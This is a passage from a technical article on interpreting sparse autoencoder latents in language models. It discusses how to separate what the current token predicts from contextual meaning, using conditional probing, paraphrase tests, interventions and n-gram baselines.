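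*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because a word such as "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best solution would be a memorised list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Because activations contain word identity, a high control score may not come from the probe's own capacity. These are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity alone, but they matter less for estimating how much word identity could contribute to a result.

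A random list of words could serve as the control for a dictionary. Suppose a probe on all the latents identifies animal words. If a probe trained on a random list of equally common words does as well, the dictionary may just have a latent for each word. A single latent that fires on most animal words is more informative, because a random list is unlikely to have its own latent. But this would be evidence only of lexical meaning, since both lists group words regardless of context.

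### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what a representation adds to a baseline such as word identity. The more common approach is to probe the representation $\phi(X)$ and the baseline $B$ separately and subtract one score from the other:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

This can be negative for a representation that contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Conditional probing instead gives the baseline to both probes:

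$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives both vectors, and $\mathbf{0}$ is an uninformative placeholder. The representation only has to supply what the baseline lacks. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates how many bits of usable information the representation adds, where "usable" means available to the chosen type of probe.

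The earlier text made up of "loan", "river" and "bank" shows the difference. The property to predict is whether a word relates to finance, which is true half the time and so has 1 bit of uncertainty. The token determines the answer for "loan" and "river" but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on "bank", which is a third of the text, so it provides 0.67 bits overall. A latent that fires only on the financial "bank" provides just 0.19 bits by itself, because it stays at zero on "loan". Subtracting the token's score from the latent's gives −0.48 bits, which wrongly suggests that the latent adds nothing to the token. Conditional probing gives +0.33 bits, which is all the information about the property that the token lacks.

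In ELMo, subtracting separate scores gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while the conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between layers was therefore of information that word identity already supplied. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that was not in the input embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. Conditioning made little difference for named entities and sentiment.

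One can apply this to a single latent by using the token indicators as $B$, the latent's value as $\phi(X)$, and a topic or word sense as the property to predict. If the probe is a linear regression scored by explained variance, the result is the latent's unique variance, as in variance partitioning. $B$ should also include position and the preceding tokens, or the latent could get credit for what they predict. The probe may need a different weight on the latent for each token, because the same value might indicate finance on "bank" and something else on "interest".

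### A report for each latent

One can also try to predict the latent's value from the token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) does this for ordinary neurons by calculating how much a neuron's variance falls once the current token, the previous token or the position is known. The most common type of neuron it found responds to a single word or word piece. The same measurements could be reported for each latent in a dictionary.

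The first entry is the latent's token share on text not used to estimate the token means. The second is how much the few preceding tokens improve the prediction of the latent's value. Most sequences are too rare to average over, but Dooms and Wilhelm's shortcut of running the model on only the last few tokens also works here. The latent's value on the shortened text depends only on those tokens, so any variance that this value explains beyond the token means comes from a short sequence. The remaining variance must come from longer context or position.

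The third entry gives the fraction of occurrences that activate the latent in different kinds of context, for each of the tokens on which it is most active. A low token share shows that a latent's activation varies between occurrences of the same token, but not whether that variation is related to meaning.

The fourth entry is the response to paraphrase. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define it as the probability that a latent active on a text $x$ is also active on a paraphrase $x'$:

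$$P_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,f_i(x)>0}\;\Pr_{x'}\big[f_i(x')>0\big]$$

A latent can have a high interpretability score and still fail in this way. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents for Gemma 2 2B with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

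Similar passages often repeat the important word. In one example, every new passage contains "watermelon", so a detector for that token would get a perfect score. A report should therefore test the latent on paraphrases that replace its main tokens, and give those results separately from results on paraphrases that keep them.

A latent can also drop out for reasons unrelated to meaning. In an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest values, a small change can push a latent just below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues found that raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in GPT-2 dictionaries lowered the paraphrase response of rare latents from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, because more of the active latents were borderline. In one such dictionary, the active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94 per cent of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1 per cent. Recording the encoder's value before the selection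 step would help distinguish latents that narrowly missed the cut-off from those that stopped responding.

In an invented example, a text of 100,000 tokens contains "bank" 400 times, 300 in its financial sense and 100 for a riverside. Latents P and Q have the same interpretability score, and each has the value 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. P fires on 380 occurrences of "bank" and nothing else. Q fires on the 300 financial uses of "bank", on 200 of the 250 occurrences of "loan", and on 1 per cent of the text's 50,000 function words.

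| Invented example | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Token share | 95% | 38% |
| Added by the two preceding tokens | 3% | 9% |
| Left for longer context and position | 2% | 53% |
| Fires on financial "bank" | 95% | 100% |
| Fires on riverside "bank" | 95% | 0% |
| Still fires when "lender" replaces financial "bank" | 2% | 80% |

Latent P detects the word "bank", and latent Q detects text about banking. Their scores can be equal because these descriptions fit the two latents equally well.

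The paraphrase entry also helps separate lexical meaning from spelling, which the token share cannot do. The GPT-2 latent for "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" probably has a high token share, as P does. But if a paraphrase replaced "solved" with "resolved", that latent should keep firing, whereas a detector for "solved" alone would stop.

### Changing the context, the token or the latent

In ordinary text, word, topic and style change together. Researchers can separate them by changing one and keeping the others as constant as possible.

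One can compare the same word in different contexts, which keeps the token fixed. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word which is a single token in GPT-2. Half the pairs use the word in the same sense and half in different senses. They checked whether the word's most active latent was the same in both sentences. The most active latent changed between senses more often in the later layers, from about layer 6.

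The test needs same-sense pairs because an SAE that activates latents at random gets a perfect result on the different-sense pairs, since its most active latent always changes. For a single latent, it is useful to compare how much its value differs between senses with how much it differs within one sense. The test should also include latents other than the most active one, which may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

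Some changes of context should not affect a latent. Bolik and colleagues compared a noun such as "shovel" with the same noun after up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay active while others also become active. But some of the noun's latents switched off, and the changes in latents did not match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. Variation across contexts is therefore weak evidence that a latent carries contextual meaning, unless the variation matches a difference that people recognise.

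Keeping the meaning fixed while changing the token is harder, since few words are exact synonyms. "Lender" and "bank" differ in tone and in the sentences they fit. The new word may also consist of several tokens, and a latent might fire only on the last one, so researchers should check the latent on every token of the word. It helps to use several replacements and to include passages with similar wording but different meanings, as Wang and colleagues did with their two sets of backtracking passages.

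Changing the text shows what a latent responds to, but testing whether the model uses the latent requires changing the latent itself while the model runs. Ma and colleagues added the directions of three candidate latents to the activations of Gemma 3 12B, at twice each one's highest value. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent, and no latent improved accuracy on mathematics problems. They describe the effects as minimal changes or losses, though some of the losses are large. Such a strong intervention might disrupt the model, and it does not separate a latent's response to the token from its response to context.

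Splitting the latent's value would separate them. If $\bar f_{i,t}$ is the latent's average value on token $t$, then

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \bar f_{i,t} + \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \bar f_{i,t}\big)$$

Subtracting $\bar f_{i,t}\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation removes the part that the token predicts, and subtracting $(f_i(\mathbf{x})-\bar f_{i,t})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ removes the rest. Comparing how much each subtraction changes the model's next-word predictions would show which part has more effect on them. However, both subtractions can produce unnatural values. For example, latent Q is always 0 or 1 but averages 0.75 on "bank", so removing the rest would set it to 0.75 on every occurrence of that token.

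A more realistic way to remove the contextual part is to replace the latent's value with its value on another, randomly chosen occurrence of the same token. On a riverside "bank", Q would then be 1 three times out of four. If this made the model more likely to continue with words about money, the model must use the information Q adds to the token. To test the token part, researchers could take the value from a different word in the same passage, though that value would also reflect the other word's immediate context.

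These experiments can miss information that the model represents in more than one place. Cho and colleagues found that after they removed single-token latents from Llama Scope dictionaries, the token's rank recovered to within a factor of two of its previous value 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Single-token latents from two other kinds of SAE on the same base model were harder to replace. Removing such latents in early layers disrupted later layers, while removing them in late layers changed the output more directly. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect at several later layers, and try removing groups of similar latents, before concluding that the model does not use what a latent carries.

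## Is the token-predictable part a nuisance or part of what the model represents?

If the current token predicts 95 per cent of a latent's variance, a researcher still has to decide whether that 95 per cent matters. The case for removing it before looking for features rests on three claims:

1. Interpretability research should look for what a model computes beyond its input.
2. What the current token predicts is not a computation of that kind.
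3. Removing it leaves the rest of the activation intact.

Dooms and Wilhelm argue roughly this when they call latents that reconstruct tokens "uninteresting", although they use a token table to estimate the token part jointly instead of removing it first.

### Why look beyond the input?

A simple text search can find every "told", so a latent that fires on every "told" adds little. It also uses one of the few dozen latents that can be active at each position, which is part of Wang and colleagues' objection to token-level SAEs. Setting the token part aside frees latents for other things. Dooms and Wilhelm found that fewer than 5 per cent of the latents in their tokenised dictionaries activated strongly on any token presented alone. The figure was 76 per cent in the public dictionary for the same layer, though perhaps by a looser criterion.

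Token latents also appear in dictionaries trained on networks that have learned nothing, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing a dictionary with one trained on a randomised copy of the model. A kind of latent that appears in both is weak evidence of what the model learned.

But a token latent from a deep layer shows that the activation still distinguishes that token, which a text search cannot show. Deep activations may not keep this information. In the Llama models that Feucht and colleagues probed, the last token of a multi-token name became much harder to identify within the first few layers.

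### What the layers add to a token

At the embedding, what the token predicts is only a vector from a table, so it involves no computation. Deeper in the model, the token mean has more parts. For a model without position vectors, it is

$$\mathbf{m}_t^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{e}_t + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}^{(j)} + \mathbf{h}^{(j)} \,\big|\, t\big]$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the token's embedding, and $\mathbf{a}^{(j)}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{(j)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer $j$. Everything after $\mathbf{e}_t$ is an average of what the layers computed on that token.

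In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J incomplete statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly. They converted the activation at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary items and counted how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top items included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

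The share of related words reached nearly 50 per cent in the later layers of both models, compared with 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 12 per cent in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings. Most of the increase came from the early MLP layers.

When a statement begins with its subject, the activation at the subject's last token depends only on the subject's tokens. A baseline built from short word sequences would therefore predict all of that activation, including the facts the model recalls about the subject, which are not in the text. If the subject's name is a single token, the mean activation for that token would also include much of this knowledge.

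The token-predictable part also contains lexical meaning. Ethayarajh used the main direction of each word's activations as a fixed vector for that word. The vectors from the lower layers of BERT and ELMo often did better on benchmarks than GloVe and FastText, two standard sets of word vectors.

One could reply that recalling a fact about a name is only a lookup, which a table could do. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a table into a language model. They argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on reconstructing static patterns such as names and set phrases. Their module, Engram, instead retrieves vectors from a hashed table, using the last two or more tokens as the key.

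Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same total size and the same computation per token. The models did best when the table received 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are idle on any one token. A 27-billion-parameter model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on a broad knowledge test and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks than an equally large model without it. They attribute the gain in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to rebuild static patterns.

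This supports part of the case for removal, because it suggests that a lookup can replace much of what the early layers do. It gives little support for calling the token-predictable part a nuisance, though, because the model improved when it had a better way of producing that part. The contribution of a given word sequence also varies with context. A gate multiplies the retrieved vector by a number between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 when the vector conflicts with the context.

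Some newer models include such tables. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gated table. In these models, researchers can read the retrieved vector directly instead of estimating it from averages, although later layers still add to it.

*Bigram Subnetworks* provides evidence that models depend on token-only computation. Removing the small set of weights that predict the next token from only the current one made the full model's predictions drastically worse. The first MLP layer had more of these weights than any other.

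The first layer also turned the activations sharply away from the current token's embedding and towards the representation of the next token. The token-predictable part of a later activation is therefore partly a prediction of the next token. For the token "San", for example, it might already point towards "Francisco".

### Frequency, position and dense latents

Models also use shallow statistics other than the current token. When a model is unsure what comes next, it can reasonably fall back on predicting each token according to how common it is. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of Pythia-410M that move the prediction towards or away from this fallback.

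To test these neurons, they fixed one at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding constant the part of the output that tracks log frequency. For the five neurons they examined closely, the effect shrank substantially, which means that much of the effect depended on frequency.

One of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens. This brings the prediction closer to the frequency distribution because, on average, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron makes the model less confident, which slightly increases its loss when its top prediction is right.

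Frequency here is that of the possible next tokens, so subtracting the current token's mean would not remove the whole effect. Also treating frequency as a nuisance variable would remove more of a mechanism the model uses to regulate its confidence.

SAE latents that fire very often raise a similar problem. Researchers often regard them as training faults, and some have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They deleted the directions of these dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on the result, which had far fewer dense latents. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not do this, so the dense ones seem to reflect something in the activations themselves.

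Many of them follow shallow properties of the text:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some in the early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- Some in the last layer raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter.
- Some regulate how evenly the model spreads its prediction over the vocabulary.

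Sun and colleagues removed individual latents in the last group while the model ran. Removing some of them changed the spread of the predictions much more than removing random latents did.

Other dense latents depend heavily on context but have no fixed meaning. In the middle layers, some come in pairs with opposite directions, each following a different idea in the passage. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered the model along such pairs, a judge model could usually identify which idea from that passage the output favoured. When it had to use examples from other passages, it rated 53 to 80 per cent of cases unclear. A low token share would identify these latents as contextual, but no single topic label would fit them.

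Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and some may just be noisy mixtures. Still, a latent's link to a shallow property is not a good reason to assume that the model doesn't use it.

### Does removal leave the rest intact?

Houghton and colleagues' analysis of words such as "walk" offers some support for the idea that an activation has separable parts. After they rescaled every dimension to the same variance, word identity accounted for 19 to 38 per cent of the variance in the deepest layers, grammatical class (noun or verb, subject or object) for 1 to 3 per cent, and the combination of word and class for 2 to 8 per cent. The remaining 56 to 72 per cent was specific to the context. Deleting the direction that separates the two classes left more than 99 per cent of the variance between words intact.

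Deleting the word directions to keep the class is much riskier. A handful of words differ along only a few directions, but GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so the differences between token means almost certainly span the whole space. Deleting all of them would leave nothing, so researchers have to delete only the main directions or subtract averages.

Part of the word-and-class combination also lies along the directions for words and classes, so deleting those directions would damage the combination. For nouns and verbs, this overlap was 11 to 24 per cent, compared with at most 6 per cent by chance.

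Subtracting a token's mean is less destructive and can leave plenty of contextual information, at least for words that often occur as both nouns and verbs. After the researchers removed the shared class direction, a probe could tell noun uses of a word from verb uses with up to 94 per cent accuracy. Each probe compared uses of a single word, so the word's own average could not help. If a word is nearly always a noun, its average contains most of the noun part, and subtraction removes it.

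The trouble with words like that is the variance they share with their context, which neither predictor owns. With a language model, one can go further by changing the token and the context separately. In the earlier example where tokens and contexts are tied, running the model on all four combinations shows that changing the token shifts the activation by 4 and changing the context shifts it by 2. The total variance of 7 then splits as follows:

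| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the token | 4 | 57% |
| Effect of the context | 1 | 14% |
| The text's habit of pairing certain tokens with certain contexts | 2 | 29% |

The last part comes from the writers of the text, and changing how the model treats tokens alone or contexts alone would not account for it. Variance partitioning put the shared part at 46 per cent, so it counted some of each variable's own effect as shared. The token mean accounts for 89 per cent. Subtracting it removes the token's effect, most of the contribution from the writers' habits, and some of the context's effect.

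Information also moves between positions, which makes it harder to tell which token it belongs to. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions. They then put every word into the same 128 sentence templates. The activations of words that had changed the answers most, such as famous names, varied least between sentences. The activations of less informative words depended more on the surrounding text.

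Tokens absorb information from earlier tokens selectively. In their illustration, "Newton" contributes more to a following "he" than to a following "she", and tests with male and female names fit this pattern. The model's information about Newton is then largely token-predictable at "Newton" but contextual at "he". Subtracting token means would remove this information at "Newton" but keep it at "he", even though it came from "Newton".

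### How rich should the baseline be?

A more basic problem with the phrase "beyond its input" is that an activation depends only on the text so far, so a baseline that can use all of that text predicts the activation exactly, leaving no remainder.

The steps towards that point can be written out. Let $\mathbf{m}_k$ be the average activation over all texts that end in the same $k$ tokens, and let $n$ be the length of the text so far. Then

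$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + (\mathbf{m}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + (\mathbf{m}_2 - \mathbf{m}_1) + \dots + (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}_{n-1})$$

Each difference averages zero over texts that share the shorter ending, so it is uncorrelated with all the differences before it. The variances of the differences therefore add up to the total variance. There is no mathematical reason to stop at one token, or at three, and call the rest meaning.

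Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measures how well rules based on short token sequences describe a model's predictions. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens, and each token is either kept, ignored or replaced with a wildcard. The rule then predicts the next token from counts of what followed matching sequences in the training data. For every prediction of a 160-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Nguyen picked the rule that best matched the model and checked whether the two ranked the same token first.

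| Longest context allowed | Best rule for each prediction | One fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 tokens | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 tokens | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 tokens | 78.0% | 56.7% |

The fixed rule always uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data. With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best rules reached 79 per cent on the stories and 68 per cent for a larger model on Wikipedia.

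Nguyen stresses that the rules describe predictions without explaining them. With seven tokens there are 378 possible rules, and the rule is chosen after seeing what the model predicted. Knowing which words matter in a sentence may be most of understanding it. The fixed rule doesn't have the advantage of that choice, but it still matches over half of the predictions. If seven-token statistics are shallow, then much of this small model's behaviour is shallow too.

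Baselines can also differ in kind. A count of each word so far predicts a text's topic well but cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man yesterday" from "the man bit the dog yesterday".

| Baseline | What it would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | the word's usual meaning | topic on most words, phrases, word order |
| Last three tokens | many names and phrases, with the facts recalled for them | topic, longer constructions |
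| Counts of all words so far | most of the topic | who did what to whom |
| All tokens so far, in order | everything | nothing |

Topic is "semantic" by the first two baselines and shallow by the third. The meaning of "semantic" therefore depends on the baseline, and a claim that a latent is semantic is incomplete without one. A narrower question, such as what the context adds to the current word, avoids this problem because the baseline, the current word, is part of the question.

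A randomised copy of the model is useful as a comparison, but it doesn't avoid the choice. Researchers can't simply subtract its activations, because its directions don't correspond to those of the trained model. They would need a regression that predicts the trained model's activations from the random ones. Because the random activations also depend on the whole text, a flexible enough regression could again predict nearly everything.

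### Where the comparison with fMRI breaks down

The mathematics of correlated predictors is the same for a voxel and a latent, but the reasons for controlling low-level properties are different.

| | fMRI | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Same stimulus twice | different responses | same activations, apart from rounding |
| Variance left unexplained | noise or a missing property of the stimulus | always a missing property of the text |
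| Changing one property alone | new stimuli and more scanning | another run on edited text |
| Changing the response itself | difficult | routine |
| The low-level variable | an outside disturbance or an early stage of processing | the input that causes the activation |

Variance partitioning is partly a substitute for experiments that neuroscientists can't easily do. Lescroart and colleagues would have needed different photographs and more time in the scanner to choose between the three explanations of the scene areas. Editing a language model's input text is much easier, though the model may process unnatural combinations, such as "photosynthesis" in a tax law, unusually.

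fMRI researchers also want to know where in the brain something happens. If edges in an image explain a response in visual cortex, then that area need not be where the brain represents objects, and another area can take that role. An activation in the residual stream offers no such division, because the embedding, the recalled facts and the topic are all parts of one vector. Discounting the token there doesn't assign it to some other place.

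One part of the fMRI approach that carries over well is testing a method where it should find nothing, as Schultheiß and colleagues did with visual cortex. The embedding layer is a better place for this test than visual cortex because its activations cannot contain any context, so any contextual features a method finds there must be errors of the method.

### Tracing circuits and finding topics

Whether to discount the token part depends on what a researcher wants to know. Tracing a circuit means working out the steps by which a model gets from input to output, and those steps begin with tokens. In Geva and colleagues' account of "Beats Music is owned by", early layers add facts about the company at the end of its name. Information about ownership then reaches the last position, and attention in the later layers picks out "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the name in the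 middle and later layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. A dictionary trained after removing everything that short sequences predict would have no latents for the first step, so the later steps would seem to have no input.

*Bigram Subnetworks* proposes the token-only mechanism as the starting point for studying other mechanisms. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it, which shows whether a behaviour depends on it. They could also test whether adding the circuit to the small bigram network is enough to produce the behaviour.

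A circuit also includes latents that no list of tokens describes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates from the model's weights which tokens tend to activate a latent, which next tokens it makes more likely, and how it changes what each attention head attends to. A latent can affect attention this way without matching any recognisable token. So for circuits, it makes sense to keep both kinds of latent and label them.

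Someone searching for latents that represent a topic or an intention has more reason to discount the activity that tokens predict. Many of the candidates in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* responded mostly to a few words, and ranking candidates by the information they add beyond those words would have placed these latents lower. It may also help to search at pronouns and other uninformative words. If Cho, Yang and colleagues are right, the activations at these words take in the most information from the context, and the words themselves reveal little about the topic.

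Discounting the token-predictable part of a latent's activation is more useful for choosing latents than for using them. A monitor for text about plant biology should count the word "photosynthesis" as strong evidence, and subtracting the token mean would remove that evidence. A monitor for deception would lose much less, because few words indicate deception as reliably.
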